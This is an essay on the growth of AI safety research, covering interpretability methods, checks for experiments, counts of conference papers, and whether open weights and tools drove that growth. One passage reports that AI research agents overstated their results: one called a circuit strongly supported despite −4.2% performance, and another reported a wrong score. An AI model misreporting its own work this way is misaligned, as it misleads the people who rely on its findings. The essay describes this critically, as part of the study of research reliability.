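A model's size doesn't reliably predict its safety either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 open models of 3 to 235 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20B was one of the three safest. Domingues and colleagues also found no clear relation between size and emergent misalignment.

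The same may be true of a model's internals. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examines three kinds of circuit in six models, some of which use grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values to save memory. In those models, each circuit was mostly in one or two heads, and disabling those heads cleanly broke it. In models with ordinary attention, the circuits were spread out and harder to disable. GPT-2 and Pythia have ordinary attention and Llama 3 has the grouped kind, so a newer and larger model could be easier to analyse. But six models are too few to separate the effect of the attention design from other differences between model families.

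### When the software changes the result

Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models. Instead of one MLP, a layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, and the layer's output may then change far more than it would from the rounding error alone.

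TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports, for example, that when the library ran Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, at 16-bit precision, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. An error of that size changes the ratio of two probabilities by about 0.2%, which is negligible for most purposes. However, the standard deviation can be this small even if the router picked a different expert for a few tokens and the errors there were much larger. The documentation recommends using higher precision or leaving the weights as the developer published them, which is the default in version 3.0.

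Patching causes a related problem that more precise arithmetic can't fix. Barez and colleagues point out that a patched activation may lead later routers to pick different experts. A researcher then can't tell how much of the effect came from the information in the activation and how much from the change of experts. Repeating the patch while forcing the routers to keep their original choices could help separate the two, although it makes the run less natural.

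Mistakes also occur in ordinary code and in how results are interpreted. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an automated checker reran interpretability experiments by AI research agents. One agent studying the indirect-object task concluded that its results strongly supported its proposed circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%. For another task, the checker got a score of 0.72 where the agent had reported 0.66.

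### What carries over

Many results from cheap experiments hold for larger models. DPO and the training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on larger models than those first tested. Emergent misalignment carried over in the opposite direction, from GPT-4o to much smaller open models. Weaknesses that researchers found in open models have also appeared in closed ones.

It is less clear what it would mean for a finding about a model's internals to carry over to another model, because no two models have the same heads in the same places. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests asking separately whether two models have parts that do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space.

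He tried this on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, its score for a text of $n$ tokens is:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Such heads appeared at a very similar time in every model size, around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In larger models they appeared somewhat earlier and became more specialised. Their position varied much more than their timing, especially between sizes. All of this ran on a 2022 Mac laptop. Trott notes that the score doesn't fully establish what the heads do, because it measures only where they attend. The largest of these models is also still tiny.

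*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for words with several meanings. Across training runs, the 14-million-parameter Pythia learned to tell the meanings apart on nearly the same schedule, but the layer containing the most important attention heads differed. A claim that models of this kind have heads with a certain function is therefore more likely to hold elsewhere than a claim about which layer those heads are in.

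Some more complex abilities also appear across model families. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), researchers altered the activations of three Llama and three Gemma models and tested whether the models could report on the change. Every model with more than 1 billion parameters did better than chance. Accuracy generally rose with size, but not at every step, so comparing only two sizes could have suggested the opposite trend.

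### A checklist

*Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of how AI models handle risk information in financial documents, includes a fairly complete set of checks. The researchers did most of their work on a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. They then tested versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, as well as a Llama, a Gemma and a closed Gemini model. They say they chose the main model because sparse autoencoders already existed for it, which is a good reason to want results from other models.

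Such checks are affordable for experiments on behaviour. In the refusal example from earlier, one clean run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama cost about $8. Adding a model of the same size from another family ($8), a 1-billion-parameter Llama ($1), a 70-billion-parameter Llama ($73) and GPT-6 Luna ($10) would bring the total to about $100, or $120 with grading. That is ten times the cost of the original run with grading, and the 70-billion-parameter model accounts for most of it.

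The following order makes sense because a result that fails an early check may not be worth taking further:

1. **Simple baseline.** Compare a training method with a better prompt, and an interpretability tool with a linear probe. Where possible, repeat the analysis on a model with random weights.
2. **Second model family.** Pick one with different pretraining data, since another fine-tuned Qwen would share most of Qwen's quirks. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), about 60% of 157,446 papers from across the sciences involved more than one family, so this is hardly an unusual demand. For work on internals, search the layers again. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to a 16-layer OLMo, it revealed almost nothing at layer 7 but much more at layers 14 and 15. Choose the layer on one set of prompts and test it on another, or the best layer may just be a lucky one.
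3. **Three or more sizes.** Decide in advance what would count as a trend. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) requires an effect to grow at both steps between three sizes, with an uncertainty interval above zero each time. One effect grew by only 1.7% between 1 and 3 billion parameters, with an interval from −0.7% to 3.7%, so it failed at that step. Also check that every model can do the basic task. The finance researchers dropped one from their comparison of document lengths because it could not rank seven levels of risk even in short texts.
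4. **Several seeds.** If the experiment involves training, repeat the training with different seeds. Sampling more answers from one trained model doesn't show whether the next run would turn out the same way. Five small LoRA runs cost at most $20.
5. **Original implementation.** Run the same prompts through the developer's own code and compare the logits, looking at the largest errors as well as the average. For a mixture-of-experts model, also compare which experts the routers pick.
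6. **Current closed model.** Repeat the behavioural part through an API if the provider's terms allow it. A matching result shows that the behaviour isn't limited to open models, but the explanation of what happens inside remains untested for the closed one.

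## Measuring the growth in language-model safety papers

The three leading general conferences on machine learning (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 48 papers about AI safety in 2022 and 744 in 2025. These figures come from a 2026 project that classified all 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
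| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The increase from 744 to 999 understates the growth in 2026 because the last row leaves out NeurIPS. ICLR and ICML together accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025. If 6.1% of those were about safety, the number of safety papers at these two conferences more than doubled in a year, from about 430 to 999.

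A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It will have made mistakes, but a constant error rate can't produce growth like this. If it caught 90% of safety papers every year and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others, then by the formula given earlier for judge models, the true share rose from 0.7% in 2022 to 6.4% in 2025, which is steeper than the measured rise. Errors that change over time are a bigger worry. A classifier may recognise a safety paper more easily if the abstract mentions jailbreaks or misalignment, and fewer abstracts did so in 2019. The early counts are also small enough for a few missed papers to change the growth estimate. If the model missed ten safety papers in 2022, the growth to 2025 was 12.8-fold instead of 15.5-fold.

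The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. Anthropic published its papers on induction heads and superposition on its own website, for example. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, most of them preprints. Its author started from about 350 papers, collected everything that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out the safety papers. The database is useful for finding papers but poor for measuring growth, because its contents depend on the starting list and it probably misses more of the older work. The author also thinks most of the papers do little to reduce the danger from AI, which is a good reason not to treat any of these counts as a measure of progress.

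### Larger conferences and a larger share

The conferences themselves grew quickly, so part of the increase would have happened even if safety had stayed equally popular. The growth from 2022 to 2025 splits into two factors:

$$\frac{744}{48} = \frac{12{,}249}{4{,}998} \times \frac{6.07\%}{0.96\%} \approx 2.45 \times 6.3 \approx 15.5$$

If the share of safety papers had stayed at its 2022 level, the three conferences would have accepted about 118 of them in 2025. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, so the conferences grew mainly because researchers submitted more papers.

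The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. Because authors submit papers months before a conference, much of the work in the 2024 papers dates from 2023.

Some of the rise in safety's share could come from language researchers changing where they publish. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), the share of their output going to general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31% by 2025, while the share going to specialist language conferences fell from about 80% to 63%. If these researchers write more safety papers than average, their move would raise safety's share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS even if no one changed what they study.

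A second count suggests that this effect is small. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three on language and three on ethics and society. A paper that moves from one of these conferences to another stays in their count. They found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, and the shares are close to those at the three general conferences:

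| Year | Share at three conferences | Share at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The two counts are not fully independent, since both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes. But Silva and Oduro also tested their labels with Google's Gemma, a model from another family. The two models' labels matched for 98% of papers on whether the paper belonged to safety or ethics. Agreement was lower on whether that concern was central to the paper (κ = 0.46), so the exact totals are less certain than the trend.

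### What counts as a safety paper

Both counts use a narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even in toy models, so the study of modular addition would qualify. They usually class social bias in language models as ethics, so an experiment on Pythia's gender bias would not count. They treat resistance to misleading inputs as safety for language models and agents, but as reliability for narrow image classifiers.

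Other reasonable rules for what counts as a safety paper give very different totals. Roytburg and Miller (2025) included robustness, uncertainty and formal verification in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of that study's safety papers in their data, but their classifier had put only 27% of them under safety and most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

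Broad definitions also give much slower growth:

| What the count covers | Definition | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Narrow | 15.5-fold, 2022–2025 |
| Ten conferences | Narrow | 38-fold, 2020–2025 |
| Six conferences | All "responsible AI" | 2.2-fold, 2022–2025 |
| Research articles in English | Very broad | About 4-fold, 2018–2023 |

The third row comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses keywords to find papers on privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. It reports that such papers have stayed near 8% of the total at the general conferences since 2019. This flat share may be partly an artefact, because the keywords probably miss many recent papers. Silva and Oduro put 10.6% of the 2025 papers at machine-learning and language conferences under safety or ethics, even without counting reliability or explanation. If the share really were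 flat, safety would have grown only by displacing related topics.

The fourth row comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a classifier to catch anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and warns that it produces some false positives. A new line of work hardly changes the total because it averages 7,500 articles a year. The 370 safety papers that the three conferences accepted in 2024 would be about 5% of that average.

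This count also stops just before the largest jump at the conferences. ETO has since added data for 2024, and growth by its definition is still modest in the United States. Articles with an American author increased by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and those with a Chinese author by 365%.

The narrow counts are the better guide to the kind of research that open models and interpretability tools made easier. The broad counts are useful because they show that a lot of older work on reliable and secure AI was never called safety research, or was called that only by some people.

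### Topics and authors

The project that covered the three general conferences also gave each of its 2,328 safety papers one of 17 topics:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause failures) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 286 | 12% |
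| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Nine other topics | 159 | 7% |

Only five papers are listed under model organisms, which is surprisingly few given how much researchers have done with them. Each paper gets a single topic, so one that uses a model organism to test an interpretability tool may be listed under interpretability. Many other model-organism papers have appeared only as preprints.

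The two narrow counts differ more on topics than on totals. At the three general conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and related work already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 and fell to 33% by 2025. The counts treat robustness in image classifiers differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Although the share of interpretability and related work fell, the number of papers rose from 19 to more than 400, because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. The share of agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents, fell from 18% to 0.6%, although the number of papers stayed at about six to eight a year.

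Most of the recent authors seem to come from outside the established safety organisations. The project searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for names from a list of such organisations, training programmes and funders, including the large AI companies. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a connection to at least one of them, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. Correcting for the estimated 10% of affiliations that the search missed would raise the 2026 figure to about 17%.

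The established organisations also published more every year, but not nearly enough to account for the total. By one estimate, the full-time technical staff of safety organisations roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 to 600, while safety papers at the three conferences increased 15.5-fold.

Over the whole period, MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led 48 of the listed papers, more than any other organisation. Google DeepMind led 42 but had an author on 107, so its researchers often contributed to work led by others. The funder Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers.

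A paper counts as "outside" if nobody on the list employed, hosted or funded its authors. A university group that has worked on safety for years, or a well-funded company laboratory, would count as outside if it isn't on the list. The figures therefore don't show how many of the papers came from small groups or from people new to the subject.

### Comparison with language-model research as a whole

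Safety papers might have multiplied simply because all research on language models grew very fast in the same years. Two counts of language-model papers help to check this. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to screen the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences, and identified 2,027 papers related to language models in 2022, 3,854 in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the papers at five conferences that had "language model" among their extracted keywords, and found fewer than 340 a year up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

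| Period | Safety papers, three conferences | Language-model papers, 77 conferences | Language-model keywords, five conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.9-fold | More than 2.7-fold |
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.7-fold | 1.8-fold | – |
| 2023 to 2025 | 7.4-fold | – | 3.9-fold |

Safety papers grew at about the same rate as language-model papers in 2023 and roughly twice as fast afterwards, so the general growth in language-model research accounts for a large part of the increase but not all of it. Xia and colleagues put language models at about 20% of the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024. Even if every safety paper that year was about language models, safety made up only about a fifth of language-model research.

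The count by Xia and colleagues is the sounder of the two, because a paper can be about language models without using the phrase in its keywords. But it ends in 2024 and covers many conferences that publish little safety research. The best comparison would use one classifier to label the same 55,794 papers for both safety and language models, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would probably show even faster growth for language-model safety, since more of the early safety papers were about other systems or pure theory.

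### Sorting the papers by the access they needed

Nobody appears to have sorted these safety papers by the level of access their experiments required. Bucknall and Trager sorted 66 papers this way, but their review stopped in April 2023, before most of the growth. CSET sorted a larger sample of open-model papers by how they used the models, but did not select for safety.

Silva and Oduro found that 37.6% of safety papers analyse a model's internals, which an ordinary API does not allow. This is the nearest substitute for the share of papers that needed access to weights. That share could be higher, because many other papers train models or use gradients to attack them. The share that needed published weights could be lower, because some researchers studied their employer's closed model or a tiny network they had trained themselves.

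A proper count would need the full text, because abstracts often don't name the model. It could go like this:

1. Draw about 200 papers from each year, or all of them in years with fewer.
2. For each main experiment, record the model, who built it and what the researchers did with it.
3. Note the access they used and, separately, the lowest level that would have been enough. A group that only sends prompts to a downloaded Llama model uses the weights but needs only an API.
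4. Have two people label some of the papers independently, and let a language model label the rest only if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other.

A share of 50% estimated from 200 papers would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large shift between years. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used a similar method to study how well researchers document their work. It covers 56,800 conference papers, with the language model's labels checked against manual ones.

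Cost is a minor obstacle. If a paper averages 20,000 tokens, all 2,328 safety papers come to about 47 million tokens. At September 2026 prices, reading them would cost about $5 with GPT-6 Luna or $470 with GPT-6 Astra, so most of the expense would be the hours people spend labelling papers by hand.

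## Judging how much of the growth the tools explain

Even an exact count of the safety papers that used downloaded weights would not show how many were written because the weights were available. Without Llama, one researcher might have written much the same paper using GPT-2 or an API. Another might have downloaded Llama only because she already thought the question was important.

### Two claims about what would have happened otherwise

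The growth that the tools explain is the difference between the number of safety papers actually published and the number that would have been published if language models had improved just as fast, and seemed just as worth studying, but outsiders had no better access to them than in 2020. In that scenario, Meta and Alibaba would have kept their weights private, OpenAI would never have opened its API to everyone, and nobody would have written TransformerLens.

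To judge how much scientific promise contributed to the growth, we can compare the actual world with one where researchers have the same downloadable models, APIs and libraries but less reason to use them for safety. They might, for instance, expect dangerous AI to work so differently from language models that experiments on current models would teach them little.

An experiment needs both a model and a reason to run it, so neither cause does much alone. This table shows the consequences with invented numbers of papers per year:

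| | Weak reasons for safety experiments | Strong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Poor tools | 50 | 200 |
| Good tools | 150 | 600 |

Suppose the field grew from 50 papers to 600 because tools improved and researchers had stronger reasons to do the work. If the tools improved first, they added 100 papers, and the stronger reasons then added 450. If the reasons came first, they added 150, and the tools then added 400. The tools' share of the growth is therefore 18% or 73%, depending on the order. In both cases, removing either cause at the end would undo most of the growth, so it is true both that most of the growth required better tools and that most of it required stronger reasons. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does, gives the tools 45%. This average divides credit between the causes, but it doesn't estimate how much the field would have grown without better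 tools.

It makes more sense to ask by what factor the tools raised the number of papers than what share they caused. In the table, good tools triple the number of papers whether the reasons are weak or strong, and strong reasons quadruple it with either set of tools. Real causes may not multiply so neatly.

The two causes also affect each other. Nanda wrote TransformerLens because he already wanted to do interpretability research, and findings made with it then persuaded others that such research was worth doing. A better open model strengthens both causes, because researchers can get it more easily than GPT-4 and have more reason to study it than GPT-2.

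### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If the tools mattered most | If scientific promise mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Papers jump after models and software come out | Papers jump after striking findings or better models, open or closed |
| Kind of access | Topics that need weights grow faster than topics that need only an API | Growth doesn't depend on the access a topic needs |
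| Small transformers | Work starts once the hardware and software exist | Work waits for ideas |
| Topics that experts find promising | They stay rare if they are hard to start on | They grow quickly |
| Other language-model research | It grows about as fast as safety | It grows more slowly than safety |

The timing of the largest jump fits the release of LLaMA in February 2023. Safety's share at the three general conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. Submission deadlines for the 2023 conferences fell between about September 2022 and May 2023, so few of those papers could have made much use of LLaMA. Deadlines for the 2024 conferences fell between September 2023 and May 2024. But ChatGPT had come out only three months before LLaMA, and funding and jobs in AI safety were growing too. Any of these could have drawn researchers in.

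Earlier releases are more informative. GPT-2's weights had been public since 2019 and GPT-J's since 2021, yet the three conferences accepted only 48 safety papers in 2022, so downloadable weights alone did not produce rapid growth. One possible reason is that good interpretability software did not exist yet, which would support the availability explanation. Another is that researchers were waiting for more capable models that were worth studying.

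**Kind of access.** In Silva and Oduro's count of ten conferences, interpretability and related work grew about 22-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 19 papers to more than 400, while all other safety topics together grew about 57-fold, from 15 to roughly 860. If access to weights had driven most of the growth, interpretability should have grown fastest, because most of it needs a model's internals. The comparison is rough because the other topics include training methods and gradient-based attacks that also need weights, and because 15 papers is a small starting number. In the count of the three general conferences, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, which suggests the opposite.

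Research outside AI safety shows a similar pattern. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers, finds that scientists who adopt large pretrained models overwhelmingly choose open-weight ones. They customised open models in 40% of cases and closed models in 18%. But between 2020 and 2023, the use of closed models grew 423% a year, compared with 24% for open models, partly because closed models started from almost nothing.

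*Position* (2025), a paper on language models in healthcare, examines 6,198 preprints whose titles or abstracts mention any of 201 influential language models. It finds that closed models have received more attention than open ones since 2022. Mentions are only weak evidence of use, because a paper may name GPT-4 just as the system it tries to outperform. Still, both papers suggest that an API or a chat website was enough for much of the new research. This supports the availability explanation but suggests that open weights account for less of the growth.

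**Small transformers.** The hardware and software for the modular-addition study existed before the ideas and know-how it needed. Know-how is part of availability, so this case is evidence against only some of the tools as an explanation for the growth. Nobody seems to have counted papers on small transformers by year, so it is also unclear how much of the growth these papers account for.

Cheap models and a leading safety researcher's approval were not enough to make control and model organisms common topics at conferences. Control researchers design safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. A small group can do some of the work on both topics with an API or with LoRA on one GPU, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that they were among the newer and promising areas. Yet since 2019 the three conferences have accepted only nine papers on control and five listed under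 model organisms, compared with 34 on scheming and deception and 657 on interpretability.

Some of the difference comes from the single-topic labels and from work that has appeared only as preprints. Most people who wrote recent safety papers also have no known tie to an established safety organisation, and they may find other topics more promising than those organisations do.

From 2023 to 2025, safety papers grew about 1.9 times as much as papers with "language model" among their keywords. A new Llama or a cheaper API helps translation research as much as jailbreak research, so general access can't easily explain why safety grew faster. Interpretability software might explain some of the difference because it mainly helps safety research, but safety topics other than interpretability also grew quickly. Funding, jobs and a growing belief that the work is worthwhile seem better candidates.

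### Mice and satellite images

A cleaner test needs a case in which access to a research resource changed abruptly while the resource itself stayed the same. Economists have studied two such cases in other sciences.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. Researchers needed costly licences to use such mice and had to report to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that lifted most of these restrictions for academics, who then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse.

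Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared 130 mice covered by the agreements with 2,041 others, most of them made with a different technique whose patent nobody enforced. Researchers who use an engineered mouse normally cite the article that introduced it, so citations show roughly how much research each mouse supports. The comparison, known as difference-in-differences, works like this:

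$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{citations to covered mice, after} \,/\, \text{before}}{\text{citations to other mice, after} \,/\, \text{before}}$$

A general rise in interest in mouse genetics raises the top and bottom of the ratio equally, so it cancels out. Murray and colleagues also adjusted for each article's age and for lasting differences between articles, and they allowed about two years for new research to be published.

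| Citations per year | Change due to the agreements |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| All citations, first three years after the delay | +22% |
| All citations, later years | +43% |
| From senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| From senior authors who had | +13%, not statistically significant |
| New keywords in the citing articles | +26% |
| Keywords already associated with the mouse | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

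Most of the extra research therefore came from newcomers and went in new directions. The type of restriction also mattered. Onco mice had already been available from a non-profit laboratory, with conditions attached, and citations to them rose by 27%. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get at all, and citations to them rose by 47% overall and more than doubled in journals of basic research. The Cre-lox figures are less certain, however, because the study included only 28 of these mice.

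Before the agreements, citations to the covered mice were not rising faster than citations to the others, which makes it more likely that the agreements caused the increase. In the published version, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) add that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new mice, although patent holders sometimes warn that free access will remove the incentive to invent.

The other case is NASA's Landsat satellites, which have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private company, which charged $4,400 per image and did not let buyers share them. When the government took the programme back in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images with colleagues for free. The images for a typical study, which used six, then cost $15,000 instead of $26,400, or nothing if a colleague already had them.

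Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, matched about 24,000 Landsat publications to the places they studied. They divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. Because of clouds and technical faults, the satellites had taken many good images of some blocks by 1985 and few of others. Cheaper images should help most where there are many to buy, so they compared blocks above and below the median number of good images, before and after prices fell in 1995.

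Better access caused publications per block to roughly triple and highly cited publications to rise about sixfold. The chance that a block had any publication in a given year rose by only about half, so repeated studies of the same places must account for much of the increase. As a check, Nagaraj and colleagues compared Landsat papers with over 50,000 other papers in the earth and environmental sciences and found that the number of Landsat papers grew faster.

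Growth came mostly from lower-ranked universities and from outside rich countries. Papers by newcomers were 15% more likely than those by earlier Landsat users to study a place that nobody had studied with Landsat before. These comparisons between groups of authors are descriptive, so they are weaker evidence of the effects of cheaper access.

### How far the comparison goes

Both cases show that easier access can increase research even when the object of study is no more promising than before. They also make it less surprising that so many safety papers now come from people outside the established organisations. In the mouse study, the effect was still growing years later, so releases from 2023 may still be adding to the number of safety papers.

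These studies measured the effect of tools in fields that were unusually ready for them, though. Geneticists already knew what they wanted to do with engineered mice, and geographers already had uses for satellite images. The results are therefore comparable to adding good tools in the right-hand column of the invented table. They provide little evidence about tools that arrive before anyone has a good reason to use them, as GPT-2 perhaps did.

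Llama 2 was both easier to get and more capable than the open models before it, whereas Cre-lox mice were the same before and after 1998. Outsiders also went from having no access to the internals of a strong model to having complete access. That is a bigger change than a 43% price cut, so the effect of open weights could be larger than either study would suggest.

Both methods measure relative growth, so the estimate would rise if some geneticists switched from another mouse to a Cre-lox mouse, even if total research did not increase. The same could happen with models, since a paper on Llama may replace a paper on GPT-2.

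### Studies of open-weight models

Only one study seems to have tried anything similar for a language model. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, linked activity on GitHub to more than 108,000 AI papers since 2019 that have an official code repository. He found a significant increase in research-related activity among language-model researchers after Meta released LLaMA.

This supports the availability explanation, but that explanation is harder to test here than it was with mice. LLaMA came out between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and those two releases could also have made the same researchers busier. Habibi himself writes of "potential effects". GitHub activity may also include a lot of work that never becomes a paper, and he did not look at safety separately. Özcan and colleagues note a similar lack of studies on the economic impact of open models.

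Better tests may be possible. NDIF's free hardware is open only to people with American ties, so one could compare how many interpretability papers on very large models came from researchers in America and elsewhere, before and after the service opened. Google DeepMind published sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 but not for rival models of similar size. If the number of papers on Gemma 2's internals then grew faster than the number on those rivals' internals, the difference would show how much the autoencoders attracted researchers, although some would only have switched models.

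### Why researchers say they chose the work

Nanda gives the tools a large role in his account of interpretability. He told 80,000 Hours that newcomers can start without much computing power, often in a free online notebook, and that the teaching material is better than in newer areas such as control. He recommends starting with the ARENA exercises, then repeating and extending a paper. He says newcomers with weekly supervision have often produced papers for top conferences in three or four months. Wiblin, who interviewed him, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

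Nanda also calls interpretability "an enormous nerd snipe", a puzzle that technical people find hard to resist. Its results look impressive, and some of its researchers are good at publicising them. This appeal is separate from scientific promise, because someone can find the inside of a neural network fascinating without expecting that studying it will make AI safer. He considers the field oversubscribed compared with other safety work and advises people without a strong preference to choose another area.

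However, he doesn't think the work is unimportant. He thinks interpretability has become more useful as researchers have taken up practical questions, and that it has drawn in some people who would otherwise not work on safety. He also points out that growth is limited by how many people experienced researchers can hire and mentor, as well as by interest.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has taught at AI safety bootcamps, is much more critical in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at that summer's ARENA course were about interpretability, and that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. He argues that researchers studied induction heads because they were easy to study. He admits that he steered too many students into the field himself.

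His figures fit the availability explanation well. ARENA teaches interpretability with ready-made exercises, so its students unsurprisingly chose interpretability projects. But the figures cover beginners who had a few days or weeks for their projects. Experienced researchers have more time to learn a difficult method, and Segerie is less confident that too many of them work on interpretability.

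Some researchers have also left mechanistic interpretability while its tools were improving. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) describes six months of work with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, including a search for the circuits behind refusal in a small Gemma model that found little of interest. Tan concluded that researchers could not agree on what a feature was and that existing methods were not helping him answer his questions about models' goals and beliefs, so he moved to behavioural experiments. Scientific promise mattered more to him than the availability of tools, though he also mentions a lack of good mentors and of motivation. Behavioural experiments are easy to start too, so he could switch with little difficulty.

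### The streetlight objection

John Wentworth, an independent alignment theorist, thinks much of alignment research is like the drunk in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there, although he lost them elsewhere. In his view, researchers choose problems on which they can make visible progress, and those are mostly not the problems that will decide whether advanced AI is safe.

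Segerie makes a related argument about particular results, such as the indirect-object circuit, which explains why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" as a single next word. He doesn't see how accumulating such explanations would reveal a deceptive model. If a company announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he would expect the company to have done so mostly by prompting. He thinks it would be more useful to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Segerie says he deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion.

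Some critics go further and doubt that experiments on language models can teach much about future systems that form new concepts of their own. Researchers often reply that working on simpler problems will build the skills needed for harder ones. The critics answer that this only postpones the harder problems, and that nothing guarantees an easy path to them from the simpler ones. They would rather give more money to newcomers with independent ideas about the central difficulties.

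Defenders of the experimental work reply that fast feedback is a scientific reason for choosing a problem. Most hypotheses about neural networks turn out to be wrong, and a researcher who can test ten in a week will discard the bad ones sooner. Nobody knows which part of the problem will prove hardest, and useful discoveries often begin with a simple experiment that gives a strange result. Researchers found emergent misalignment by accident, for example. Defenders also prefer real models to imagined ones, because results from a real model can contradict the theory.

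This reply makes the two explanations harder to separate. A researcher who picks interpretability because she can test an idea in an afternoon is responding to the availability of tools, but she may also be right that she will learn more that way. The reply doesn't fully answer Wentworth, because quick feedback doesn't make an unimportant question important.

The objection is about the value of the work, so it could be true whatever caused the growth. Cheap equipment is not enough to make a topic popular, though. Theory needs almost no equipment, yet in Silva and Oduro's count of ten conferences, papers on agent foundations stayed at about six to eight a year. Theory has less teaching material and slower feedback than empirical work, and perhaps reviewers at machine-learning conferences like it less.

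### The range of answers

The studies of mice and satellite images allow a rough calculation. If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2022 level, the three conferences would have accepted about 118 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744, a difference of about 626. The calculation assumes that the tools multiplied the number of safety papers by 1.3, as the agreements did for citations to mice, or by 3, as better access did for Landsat papers. It also assumes that everything else together multiplied the number by the remaining factor.

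| Effect of the tools | Extra papers if the tools came first | Extra papers if the tools came last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, as with the mice | 35 (6%) | 172 (27%) |
| 3 times, as with Landsat | 236 (38%) | 496 (79%) |

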